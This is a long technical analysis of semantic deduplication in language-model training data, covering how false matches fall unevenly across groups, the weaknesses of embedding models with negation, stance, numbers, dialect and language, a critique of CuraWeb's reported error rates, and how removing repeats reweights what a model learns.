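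The 2017 study found a similar pattern in ordinary hospital admissions. From 1998 to 2003, the existing rules missed 6.8% of true matches for White patients and 11.7% for patients in the "Chinese/Other" category. The NHS number was missing from 38% of White patients' records in that period and from 62% of "Chinese/Other" records. By 2010 to 2015, when record keeping had improved, the missed-match rates had fallen to 0.3% and 0.9%. The gap shrank in percentage points, but the ratio between the groups grew from 1.7 to about 3. Adding Fellegi-Sunter weights to the existing rules also narrowed the gap, cutting the missed-match rates for the earlier period to 2.0% and 2.7%.

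Error rates can vary as much by geography as by ethnicity. Randall and colleagues removed duplicates from four large Australian health datasets and compared the results with carefully checked links. In Western Australian hospital data, 5.6% of the matches involving people in remote areas were false, compared with 0.2% in major cities. The software missed 10.4% of true matches in remote areas and 3.7% in major cities. Choosing a separate threshold for each type of area made almost no difference, which suggests that the records contained too little information to tell people apart.

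These disparities are common but not universal. *Data Linkage*, a 2010 review by Bohensky and colleagues, covered 14 studies of linkage by ethnic or racial group. Seven found lower linkage rates for minorities, five found no difference and one found lower rates for Australian-born mothers, who more often used private hospitals that didn't record full names. In *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors*, people in Black and mixed ethnic groups were more likely than others to be matched correctly. Randall and colleagues found that linkage was worse in poorer areas of Western Australia but better in poorer areas in the New South Wales hospital data. Barboi and colleagues found lower accuracy in newborn screening records than in general patient records for Asian, Black and White patients, so dataset quality affected all three groups.

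Some of the largest reported gaps are also hard to interpret. When researchers linked the 2011 census to NHS registers for *Ethnic differences in COVID-19 mortality in the second and third waves*, the odds of failing to link were 4.11 times as high for Chinese people as for White British people, and 5.81 times as high for the "other" group. But some of those people may not have been in the registers at all, in which case there was no match to find. Randall and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for duplicates within one dataset at a time.

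Uneven linkage doesn't always change a study's conclusions. *Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health* linked only half of a mental health provider's records to the census, with some of the lowest linkage rates among ethnic minorities. Weighting the linked records to correct for this barely changed the mortality estimates.

These figures can't be used to estimate error rates for training data, because web pages don't have NHS numbers and an embedding model makes different mistakes from a clerk. But the health studies are good evidence that even when the overall error rate is low, the rate in one group can be several times higher, and that only a breakdown by group can reveal this.

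### What a survival rate can hide

The simplest way to check deduplication for uneven effects is to count how much of each group is left. A group's survival rate is the share of its items that remain. It depends on three quantities:

- d is the share of the group's items that are surplus copies, meaning all copies of a text beyond the one worth keeping.
- r is the share of those surplus copies that the software catches.
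- f is the share of distinct items that the software wrongly removes.

Surplus copies make up d of the group, so removing r of them takes away d·r. Distinct items make up the other 1 − d, and wrongly removing f of them takes away (1 − d)·f. What remains is

survival rate = 1 − d·r − (1 − d)·f

Missed matches lower r, the share of surplus copies removed, and false matches raise f, the share of distinct items wrongly removed. In this invented example, group A is large and repetitive, and group B is small and mostly original. The software catches 80% of surplus copies in both groups but wrongly removes 5% of A's distinct items and 20% of B's.

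| | Group A | Group B | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items before deduplication | 900,000 | 100,000 | 10.0% |
| d, r, f | 0.4, 0.8, 0.05 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | |
| Survival rate | 65% | 74% | |
| Items after deduplication | 585,000 | 74,000 | 11.2% |
| Distinct items wrongly removed | 27,000 | 18,000 | |
| Items after error-free deduplication | 540,000 | 90,000 | 14.3% |

Deduplication removed distinct items from group B at four times the rate it did from group A. B's share still rose from 10% to 11.2%, but only because A had so many more copies to remove. Without errors, B's share would have been 14.3%. An auditor who looked only at shares would mistakenly conclude that deduplication helped B.

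Both kinds of error lower B's share here. If the software had made no false matches but still missed a fifth of the copies, B's share would have been 13.1%, since most of the missed copies belong to A. If it had caught every copy but made the same false matches, B's share would have been 12.3%.

B's share would have stayed at 10% if B's survival rate had equaled A's 65%, which happens when f for group B is 0.3. The software could therefore have deleted almost 30% of B's distinct items, nearly six times A's rate, and B's share would still have risen.

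The opposite mistake is also possible, because the share of a group that consists mostly of copied spam can fall sharply without the loss of any distinct item. Survival rates are easy to calculate, but many combinations of d, r and f can produce the same rate. To tell these combinations apart, people have to read a sample of the deleted items alongside the items that each one matched.

### Why crowding matters

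One reason f can differ between groups is that some items have more near neighbors than others. Each neighbor in the same cluster is another chance of a false match. If each is falsely matched with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an item with n neighbors has at least one false match is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A false match doesn't always delete the item in question, because SemDeDup removes only the lower-ranked member of a pair. For an item with a random place in the ranking, that roughly halves the risk when false matches are rare. With p = 0.001, the figures are:

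| Neighbors | Chance of at least one false match | Chance of wrongful deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

The software's accuracy per pair is the same in all three rows, so a test on random pairs would show 99.9% for each, even though an item in the last row is about 74 times as likely to be removed as one in the first.

Independence is a simplification. If an embedding model doesn't capture some detail, a text may falsely match every neighbor that differs only in that detail. Items with 100 neighbors would still average 0.1 false matches each, but fewer than 9.5% of them would have any, and those that did would usually have several.

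Records about people also contain groups of different individuals who are hard to tell apart. Randall and colleagues note that a very large proportion of Vietnamese women have the middle name Thi, so agreement on that name says little about identity. Twins are the clearest example. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* reports that when researchers linked English babies to their mothers, multiple births made up 2.7% of the correct matches but about 20% of the false ones.

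Whether a minority group is crowded depends on how many items it has and how widely the embedding model spreads them out. Suppose a group has N distinct items spread evenly over a region of volume V. The number of neighbors within a fixed distance of an item is then proportional to N/V. Group B is more crowded than group A if

N_B / V_B > N_A / V_A, or equivalently V_B / V_A < N_B / N_A

In the two-group example, B has 90,000 distinct items and A has 540,000, so B is more crowded if it occupies less than a sixth of A's volume. A small group has a lower N, which reduces crowding, so it loses more only if the model embeds it in a disproportionately small space.

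That could happen to forum posts in a dialect that the embedding model represents poorly. If the embeddings capture the dialect but little of the content, posts about rent, football and religion could all end up close together, and deduplication would delete many of them as copies of each other. *D4* points out that SemDeDup, by definition, thins out the dense regions within a cluster, whether they are dense because of copies or because the embeddings lack detail. The next section takes up the empirical question of how often embedding models make this kind of mistake.

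Isolated content, by contrast, is less likely to be removed by mistake. A village history in a language with few other pages online may have no close neighbors that the software could confuse it with. *Causal Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in records about people. Those with unusual details are less likely to suffer either kind of error, so a linked dataset contains too many of them. SemDeDup adds to this effect because it usually keeps less typical copies.

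The same minority can have both unusual and everyday texts. Deduplication would keep the unusual ones and remove many of the everyday ones, so a model would be trained on a less typical sample of the group's texts even if the group's total share of the data had grown.

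## Which texts embeddings wrongly treat as duplicates

Developers who use semantic deduplication seldom report how often it matches texts that aren't duplicates. *CuraWeb* is an exception, reporting high error rates even for pages with nearly identical embeddings. It describes an English dataset of 2 trillion tokens that the Chinese technology company Meituan built from Common Crawl. Evidence on which kinds of text cause the errors comes mostly from studies of search and text comparison, which measure what embedding models miss but don't test deduplication itself.

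### How often similar pages are not duplicates

The Meituan team removed near-identical pages with MinHash, then clustered the rest by embedding and checked some clusters by hand. They still found two kinds of repetition. Some pages were the same page crawled again after small updates. Others shared a template and differed in only a few values, such as tax calculators for different jurisdictions. A single cluster could hold hundreds of thousands of pages.

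The team then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label pairs of pages with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 1.

| Cosine similarity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 37.5% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 34.8% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 42.2% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 54.5% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 65.8% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 71.6% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 85.0% |

Neither the paper nor its appendix defines this rate, but it is most plausibly the share of pairs in each range that GPT-4o did not consider duplicates. It can't be the usual statistical false-positive rate, which is the share of true non-duplicates that a rule flags by mistake, because a rule that flags every pair above 0.90 would score 100% in every row. If the first reading is right, between 35% and 55% of the pairs flagged by a hard threshold of 0.95 would be false matches. The exact figure depends on how many pairs fall in each range, which the paper doesn't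 report.

This rate differs from the share of distinct pages that deduplication wrongly removes (f in the previous section). A page with one false match may also have several true ones, and deleting it then does no harm. The rate would probably be lower in a dataset that had not been through MinHash, since MinHash removes the easiest true duplicates and leaves the doubtful pairs.

GPT-4o's labels are also hard to assess, because the paper gives no sample size, no comparison with human labels and no wording for the question GPT-4o answered. Two tax calculators for different places are the same kind of page but contain different information, so whether they count as duplicates depends on how the question was worded. The team calls such pages "semantically equivalent", so its error rates may understate the errors for anyone who wants to keep both.

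Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026) set a stricter and clearer test in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* They studied software that reuses a stored answer when a new question has a similar embedding, and asked a Llama model whether a complete, correct answer to the old question would also completely and correctly answer the new one. In two of their datasets, only 2% to 4% of the sampled matches passed, though the similarity threshold was low, at 0.55. The same model gave mostly the same verdicts when run on a second system. The team cautions that this shows the judge is consistent, not necessarily correct. The same caution applies to GPT-4o's labels.

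Oddly, pairs above 0.99 in the table have a slightly higher error rate than pairs just below. This could be chance, or it could come from templated pages that differ only in a single number or place name, since these can have almost identical embeddings but state different facts.

### The same threshold in different models

The Meituan team compared four embedding models on the GPT-4o labels. It rejected jina-v3, which had error rates above 40% in the high-similarity ranges, and blamed a "severe prefix bias", meaning that the start of a page influences its embedding too much. Two sizes of Qwen3 separated duplicates from non-duplicates less well than the team wanted. The team chose EmbeddingGemma, a small model from Google, because its error rate fell most steadily as similarity rose. Its advantage over jina-v3 may be modest at the highest similarities, because the rates in the table probably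 come from EmbeddingGemma, and they also exceed 40% for similarities between 0.96 and 0.98.

Independent tests confirm the prefix bias. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026), Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, in many different orders, and measured how similar the document's embedding was to each article's own embedding. With both jina-v3 and a second model, mGTE, the document's embedding was most similar to that of whichever article came first. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large has the same tendency. On one dataset in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), its embedding of a full text had a similarity of 0.87 to the beginning, 0.75 to the middle and 0.73 to the end.

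*Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) reports that after the middle half of a document's sentences was deleted, the median similarity to the original was still 95%. Shuffling the sentences didn't remove the bias toward the beginning of a text, so it doesn't arise only because writers put important points first. The researchers suspect it comes from software cutting off the ends of long texts during training, which leaves models with more beginnings than endings to learn from.

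Web pages often open with the same text. Two pages from a legal aid charity might begin with the same three paragraphs about the charity, then explain eviction on one page and asylum claims on the other. No one has measured how often deduplication mistakes such pages for duplicates, but judging by the similarity scores, it easily could.

Similarity thresholds don't transfer between embedding models because each model has its own scale. Kulkarni and colleagues found that random pairs of user questions had an average similarity of about 0 in MiniLM and between 0.69 and 0.76 in gte-base. When they applied their MiniLM threshold of 0.55 to gte-base, every question matched something. Even a threshold of 0.95 is much closer to the average for random pairs in gte-base than in MiniLM. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.41 between unrelated documents in EmbeddingGemma.

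Public rankings of embedding models don't solve this problem because, according to *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026), the standard measures depend only on whether a model ranks better matches above worse ones, not on the size of the scores. A model could rank pairs perfectly and still give unrelated texts a score of 0.90. Kulkarni and colleagues adjusted for differences in score scale between models by setting each model's threshold at the same percentile, which gave 0.85 for gte-base. This makes the same share of pairs match in each model, but it doesn't show that the matches are correct.

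### Voting on doubtful pages

To reduce errors, the Meituan team replaced the single cutoff with a points system. The appendix to *CuraWeb* sets out the steps, which the software follows within each cluster:

1. Take the next batch of unprocessed pages. If two of them are more similar than a strict threshold, only the earlier one can be a "leader".
2. Compare each leader with every other unprocessed page in the cluster.
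3. Add points to the other page's running total according to the similarity, from 2 points at 0.90 up to 8 points at 0.99.
4. Mark that page as a duplicate if its total reaches 10.
5. Set aside the batch and all marked pages, and start again with the next batch.

A page is deleted when its matches total 10 points, and no single match is worth that much. A page whose only match is at 0.995 gets 8 points and stays, even if the match is a true duplicate. A second match at 0.91 would add 2 points and delete the page. Five matches at 0.91 would also delete it, although a hard threshold of 0.95 would have kept it. Voting is therefore less likely than a hard threshold to delete pages with few neighbors, but it can be more likely to delete pages with many. Pages with the most neighbors are likely to be in the crowded regions described in the previous section.

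The published steps also seem to allow a worse outcome, because leaders in the same batch can add points to each other. If three leaders each have a similarity of 0.97 to the other two, each receives 12 points, and the software deletes all three. A strict threshold below 0.97 would prevent this, but the paper doesn't give its value, and the real software may include a safeguard that the published steps omit.

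The team reports that voting cut the error rate from 37.5% to 28.03% in the top range, and by more in the lower ranges. The table compares these results with a simple calculation. If each match is worth w points, a page needs 10/w matches to reach 10 points. If each match is false with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all are false is p^(10/w).

| Cosine similarity | Points per match (w) | Published rate after voting | p^(10/w), using the earlier rates as p |
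|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 28.03% | 29.35% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 21.89% | 22.14% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 23.13% | 23.74% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 29.70% | 29.70% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 35.49% | 35.12% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 34.45% | 32.84% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 44.37% | 44.37% |

The two columns agree exactly in both rows where 10/w is a whole number and differ by at most 1.7 percentage points in the rest. This pattern strongly suggests that the team calculated the paper's figures from the earlier rates, assuming independent errors, and did not check a sample of deleted pages, although the paper calls the figures empirical.

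False matches are often correlated. If the embeddings barely reflect state names, a page about tenants' rights in Vermont could collect points from the same site's pages for dozens of other states. Voting protects a page from one or two accidental matches, but much less when the model consistently misses a detail.

### What a stable topic mix can hide

Semantic deduplication reduced *CuraWeb* from 7.97 billion pages to 6.42 billion, a cut of 19.4%. The team checked the effect on 26 broad topics by calculating entropy, which measures how evenly the pages are spread:

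H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pages in topic i. With 26 topics, entropy peaks at 4.70 bits, when all topics are equally common. It fell only slightly, from 4.427 bits to 4.417, and the team concludes that its pipeline did not inadvertently suppress specific domains.

Entropy can't support that conclusion. Deleting 19.4% of each topic would leave entropy unchanged, whether the deleted texts were chosen at random or were the most accurate ones. Entropy would also stay the same if two topics swapped sizes.

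Another table in the same paper shows a much larger shift, with the share of pages about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) falling from 25.11% to 19.49% at the semantic deduplication step. Given the page counts, this means the step removed about 37% of STEM pages, compared with 13% of all others. The removals could be justified if STEM pages were unusually repetitive, and the team did find many extra duplicates in mathematics and physics. They could also reflect the error the team warns about, in which specialist pages score as similar because they share technical vocabulary.

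Later steps raised the STEM share to 33.58%, mostly by favoring pages that scored high for knowledge and reasoning. This gave the remaining pages more weight but didn't restore any that deduplication had removed.

The team also reports a rise in lexical diversity, defined as the number of distinct word sequences divided by the total number. But in samples of 50 million pages, the number of distinct sequences fell by about 3%, and the ratio rose only because the total fell faster.

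If the published rates after voting applied to whole pages, 22% to 44% of the 1.55 billion deletions would have been wrong. As a rough estimate, the software would then have removed 340 million to 690 million distinct pages, or 5% to 10% of all the distinct pages it processed. Benchmark scores can improve despite such losses. In the team's own comparison, a model with 3 billion parameters performed better with semantic deduplication than without it.

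### Negation

A text and its denial use almost the same words, and embedding models often place them very close together. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of two headlines that people rated as nearly equivalent, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Nine embedding models gave the pair similarities of 0.82 to 0.95. They gave the first headline and a simple negation of it similarities of 0.93 to 0.97. Eight of the nine rated the negation as closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth rated them equal. With at least three of the models, deduplication at a threshold of 0.95 would treat the headline and its negation as duplicates.

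The example is worse than average. Across a larger set of sentence pairs that people considered close paraphrases, the models placed the original sentence closer to its paraphrase than to the negation about 77% of the time. When the paraphrase was only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time.

Larger models can do better. Cao also used a harder test, in which a model must pick the true paraphrase from three sentences that combine negation with opposites, such as "not bad" for "good". Eight general-purpose models averaged 59%, compared with 33% for guessing. The 7-billion-parameter gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored 82%, but two other models built on large language models scored only 55% and 59%. Giving more weight to the parts of the embeddings that respond to negation raised the eight general-purpose models' average to 75%, so the embeddings contain more information about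 negation than ordinary cosine similarity uses.

More recent work finds the same weakness in models that match text with sound. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that in one such model, WAVE-7B, negating a sound moved the text's embedding only 12% as far as replacing the sound with a different one. Descriptions that differed in which sound was absent, such as "a dog barking but no rain" and "rain but no dog barking", had an average similarity of 0.90. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tries to correct the problem by training on artificial examples that include both negated and hedged statements.

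All of these measurements use short texts. Whole web pages rarely differ by a single "not", so the direct risk is probably greater for collections of short instructions, including contrast pairs in safety data.

### Opposing arguments

People who disagree about an issue usually write about the same things. One person might write that cities should ban cars from their centers because the air would be cleaner, and another that they shouldn't because shops would lose customers. An embedding can capture the topic the two texts share but little of their disagreement.

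Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of three models, 39.7% of the results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Removing words such as "supporting" or "attacking" from the instruction changed the similarity scores of wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average, so the model had made little use of those words.

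Additional training cut the wrong-side results to 2%, but it also raised the share of results that took the requested side of a different claim, from 5.6% to 12.9% on another set of arguments. A model that is better at distinguishing sides may be worse at distinguishing subjects, and deduplication requires it to distinguish both.

This study measured the similarity between a search request and an argument, so high similarity between two opposing arguments is an inference. That similarity may not often exceed 0.95, because opponents give different reasons as well as different conclusions. Texts with a fixed form are at greater risk of being wrongly treated as duplicates. Two petitions on the same bill may differ only in whether they ask a senator to vote for or against it. If deduplication treats them as copies, their order in the cluster determines which side's petition is removed.

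### Names, places and numbers

Embedding models can distinguish texts that differ only in names. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) took short summaries of films and books and made 20 versions of each by changing the names of people and countries. In one example, Mike from Belgium becomes Dwayne from France. The average similarity between versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across 14 models, so deduplication with a similarity threshold of 0.95 would usually keep them all.

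Names can even outweigh the plot. The same study compares three stories:

- "Alejandro gently examined the injured bird. He gave it food."
- "Jelani tenderly inspected the wounded bird and gave it a meal to eat."
- "Alejandro tracked the injured bird. He used it as his food."

Thirteen of the 14 models rated the first story closer to the third, in which Alejandro eats the bird, than to the second.

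These results seem to conflict with the original SemDeDup experiments, where placeholder pages that differed only in a person's name were among the first the software removed. The likely explanation is that the share of the text that changes is different. A plot summary mentions its characters repeatedly, while a template may contain one name among hundreds of identical words. This is an inference, since neither study varied the share of changed words directly. If it is right, long official templates are more likely than stories to be wrongly removed. For example, two states' pages on how to register to vote can be almost identical, yet readers need the details that differ.

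Embedding models have more trouble with changed numbers than with changed names. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two possible answers, such as "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores were at chance for four-digit whole numbers, and the best single result was 74%, for decimals such as 0.8.

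A model could fail this test because its embedding loses the number, or because the embedding keeps the number but doesn't reflect that 20 is more than 15. Only the first failure would cause a false match. The results still give little reason to trust embeddings with texts where a number matters, such as two medical notes that are identical except that one gives the patient's blood pressure as 120/80 and the other as 180/110.

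### Dialect

High similarity between dialects can mean that an embedding model is working as intended. Yang used EmbeddingGemma, the model Meituan chose, to compare standard American English with other varieties. Automatic rewrites into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English each averaged above 0.98 similarity to the originals. Real tweets in African American English averaged 0.92 similarity to versions people rewrote in standard English. A typical pair might be "They be working late on Fridays" and "They usually work late on Fridays".

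A reasoning problem has the same meaning in standard English and African American English, so a search engine should treat the two versions as equivalent. But a model can learn different things from them during training. Yang tested this with nine language models by calculating gradients, which describe how training on a text would change a model's parameters. The gradients for matching problems in the two varieties were less similar than those for unrelated documents in standard English. Removing one version as a duplicate would therefore discard useful training material for a model that should understand both varieties. Yang also found that current language models reason less accurately about problems in African American English, but did not test whether deduplication contributes to this gap.

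The direct risk for web text may be small. Most posts in a dialect have no counterpart in standard English, and with an average similarity of 0.92, many of the pairs that do exist would fall below a deduplication threshold of 0.95. The risk is greater for synthetic data, because developers sometimes make many versions of each example to teach a model to handle different ways of writing, and semantic deduplication could remove those versions.

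As noted in the previous section, an embedding model might also place unrelated posts close together because they share a dialect. Yang's results don't show whether this happens, because they come from comparing texts with the same meaning across dialects. Testing it would require comparing unrelated texts within one dialect.

### Languages that the model knows poorly

There is direct evidence of this kind of crowding for whole languages. In a test reported in *LANGSAE EDITING* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), the model multilingual-e5-large ranked texts largely by language. It searched a collection of 4,880 passages, the same 488 in each of ten languages. For each of 900 questions in Chinese, the researchers took the top 20 results and set aside the correct passage in all its translations. On average, 17.0 of the remaining results were irrelevant passages in Chinese, and only 0.4 were in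 any other language.

The team then removed the parts of the embeddings that signal language. The number of irrelevant Chinese passages fell to 5.3, and the search found far more of the correct translations.

A simplified model explains the effect on deduplication. Suppose that a share λ of an embedding's squared length represents the text's language, and the rest represents its meaning. If two texts in the same language have meanings with similarity s, their cosine similarity is

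λ + (1 − λ)s

Suppose λ is the strength of the language signal and s is the similarity of two texts' content. If the texts share a language and λ is 0, they need s = 0.95 to reach a threshold of 0.95. If λ is 0.3, s = 0.93 is enough, and if λ is 0.5, s = 0.90 is enough. A single threshold is therefore effectively looser in languages with a strong language signal. For texts in different languages, the similarity is only about (1 − λ)s, so deduplication tends to miss translations. This agrees with Yang, who measured average similarities of 0.53 to 0.87 between tweets and their translations into six languages.

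This bias can affect even languages with plenty of training data, such as Chinese. It could be worse for languages that an embedding model handles poorly. If the model captures little of a text's meaning, the language signal makes up more of the embedding, which raises λ. The model may also miss real differences in meaning, which raises s. Both effects would push unrelated texts toward the threshold, so deduplication would delete more distinct texts in those languages than in English. This is a prediction, since none of these studies counted false matches by language. It also doesn't apply to CuraWeb, which removed non-English pages at the start.

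Pages that mix languages may also be wrongly treated as duplicates. Schuhmacher and colleagues found that English articles were well represented in a document's embedding wherever they appeared, while later articles in languages such as Hindi and Korean had less influence. If two community newsletters opened with the same English notice but continued with different Hindi articles, their embeddings would mostly reflect the notice, and semantic deduplication could remove one newsletter along with all of its Hindi text.

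## How removing repeats changes the weight of what remains

Even error-free deduplication changes what a model learns. A text that appears 500 times in a training set affects the model more than one that appears once, and deduplication removes that difference.

### Repetition as a weight

During training, a model repeatedly adjusts its parameters to reduce its average prediction error, called the loss. If text i has loss ℓᵢ and appears cᵢ times, the average over the whole training set is

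L = Σ cᵢℓᵢ / Σ cᵢ

The number of copies therefore acts as a weight. Perfect deduplication, which removes every extra copy and nothing else (r = 1 and f = 0 in the earlier survival formula), sets every cᵢ to 1. The table shows the effect on an invented collection of 1,000 documents of equal length.

| Distinct texts | Copies of each | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cookie notice | 500 | 50% | 0.3% |
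| 100 news articles | 3 | 30% | 33.2% |
| 200 personal essays | 1 | 20% | 66.4% |

The collection has 301 distinct texts, with an average of 3.3 copies each. Deduplication multiplies each text's share by this average divided by the text's number of copies, so only texts with fewer copies than average gain share. Each essay's share grows 3.3-fold, while the notice's share falls to about 1/150 of what it was.

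The shift can be large in real pipelines. Exact and fuzzy deduplication removed about three-quarters of the documents in the Olmo 3 web pipeline, which roughly quadrupled the share of each document that had no copies, before the developers adjusted the mix by topic and quality. In CuraWeb, the semantic step came after MinHash and removed 19.4% of pages, which raised the share of each remaining page by only 24%.

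Removing repeats gives each remaining text a larger share of the dataset. In a single pass over the data, the model still trains on each of these texts once. It trains on them more often if the developers keep the length of training fixed and make more passes over the smaller dataset.

### How much an extra copy is worth

The formula gives the hundredth copy of a text as much weight as the first, but a model usually learns less from it. Chai and Xiong measured how quickly the value of repeated text falls in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026). They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for up to 16 passes, then calculated how much fresh text would have given the same loss on unseen text.

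A token in the second pass over the data was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after about four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. These figures measure how much repetition helps a model predict other text. Later copies may still help it learn the repeated text itself, including the exact wording.

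Repeating only part of the training data can make a model worse at predicting everything else. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used repeated documents for 10% of each model's training tokens and varied how many distinct documents made up that 10%. Intermediate numbers of repeats did the most damage. For a model with 344 million parameters, the estimated worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 155 times. The most damaged run did only as well as a run without repeats that used 67% of the compute.

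Repetition generally did the most harm between two extremes, a large pool of documents repeated a few times and a tiny pool repeated thousands of times. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that harm peaks there because of a trade-off between memorizing the repeated documents and learning patterns that apply to others. Removing heavily copied text can therefore help a model even if there is nothing wrong with the text.

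### When different wordings act as copies

Two differently worded texts could also act as repeats for a model if it learns the same thing from both. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues tested this in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) using gradients, the measure Yang used for dialects. They altered 1,000 educational web pages in several ways, such as dropping 5% of the words, capitalizing every other letter, or translating the page into Chinese, French or German. They then compared the gradient of each altered page with that of the original.

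In weaker models, the gradients of some altered pages were no closer to the original page's gradient than those of unrelated English pages, because they mostly reflected surface features such as the language. In stronger models, the altered pages' gradients were consistently closer. This alignment grew during training, and larger models reached a given level in fewer steps. Yang found no such alignment between dialects, so the effect may not extend to every kind of rewording.

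If the finding holds for the largest models, the weight of an idea depends on how often it appears in any wording. Suppose 50 websites explain in their own words how to treat a burn. Deduplication by matching text would keep all 50 explanations, but semantic deduplication might keep only one or a few. Semantic deduplication could therefore reduce the weight of widely repeated ideas as well as widely copied texts.

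Kazdan and colleagues also examined how the number of close neighbors grows with the size of a dataset. They used EmbeddingGemma to embed about 190 million deduplicated pages, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and found each page's nearest neighbor. As the samples grew, the average gap between a page and its nearest neighbor (1 minus their cosine similarity) at first shrank according to a power law, as it would for evenly scattered embeddings. Above 10 million pages, it shrank much faster. For a dataset of machine-written text, this faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size.

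Pairs of similar pages that were already in the collection could explain at least part of this. If a page has exactly one close match among 190 million pages, a random sample of 1 million that includes the page has a 0.5% chance of also including its match. In a sample of 100 million, the chance is over 50%. A developer who estimates the removal rate from a small random sample could therefore greatly underestimate how much a fixed threshold will delete from the full dataset.

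The CuraWeb tests suggest, however, that texts with similar embeddings aren't necessarily duplicates. Some of Kazdan and colleagues' "semantic collisions" may be different texts that the embedding model doesn't distinguish.

### The effective number of documents

The same study gives a formula for how much redundancy reduces the useful size of a dataset. Suppose a model trains on n documents drawn at random from K equally common meanings. Let ρ (rho) measure how closely the gradients of two documents with the same meaning align, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. The documents then provide as much independent information as

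n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

The formula follows from counting pairs. Any two documents have the same meaning with probability 1/K, so the average correlation between their gradients is ρ/K. Each document can overlap in this way with n − 1 others, which gives the term ρ(n − 1)/K. For 1,000 documents and 100 meanings, the results are:

| ρ | n_eff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 167 |
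| 1 | 91 |

Adding documents can't raise n_eff above K/ρ, which is 1,000 when ρ is 0.1 but only 200 when ρ is 0.5. According to the gradient results, ρ rises as models improve, so the same dataset is effectively smaller for a stronger model.

When some meanings are more common than others, K becomes 1/Σw², where w is each meaning's share of the documents. If we treat each distinct text in the invented collection above as one meaning, K is about 4 before deduplication because half the documents are the same cookie notice, and it rises to 301 afterwards.

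The team lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates, so it used exact repeats as a stand-in, which it describes as a worst case. Models with 34 million to 344 million parameters trained on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. A small pool barely affected the smallest models but limited performance more as model size increased.

Part of that difference arises because training length grew in proportion to model size. The largest model trained on about ten times as much text as the smallest, so it repeated each pool about ten times as often. The team found that a formula based only on the amount of reuse could badly underestimate the damage in the most extreme case, which suggests that larger models are also more sensitive to each repeat.

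These runs don't show that semantic duplicates harm a large model as exact ones do, or that removing them helps. The formula also treats every difference between two versions of a text as noise, including dialect, tone and details found in only one version. A developer who wants a model to learn those differences would want a larger K than one who cares only about the main point.

### What FineWeb's older crawls had left

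Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) at Hugging Face found that more thorough deduplication could leave a worse mix of text. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes how they built an English dataset from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They first ran MinHash across all the snapshots, starting with the newest, and removed any page from an older snapshot that matched one in a newer snapshot. The oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their data. A model trained on a sample of what was left did little better than one trained on data without deduplication.

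To find out why, the team examined a snapshot from 2013. Deduplication had kept about 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team deduplicated the removed part separately, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on those and another on the kept part. The model trained on the removed pages scored higher. The kept pages contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text.

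Most of the removed pages still had a copy in a newer snapshot, so their content remained but had much less weight. A reference page that stayed online for ten years could appear in dozens of snapshots, while a spam page that soon vanished might appear in one. Deduplication across snapshots gave the two pages equal weight.

Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a longer online account of the project, contains a simulation that helps explain why removing the copies brought so little benefit. It uses a hypothetical dataset of 20 trillion tokens in which every page has exactly 100 copies. The test models trained on 350 billion tokens, or 1.75% of such a dataset, so they would train on each distinct page only 1.75 times on average. Going by Chai and Xiong's results, training on a page a second time helps nearly as much as training on a new one. Deduplication therefore prevented little wasteful repetition,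 but it made the models more likely to train on pages that had appeared only once.

Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page that appeared in several snapshots kept one copy in each. This left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and produced better models. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

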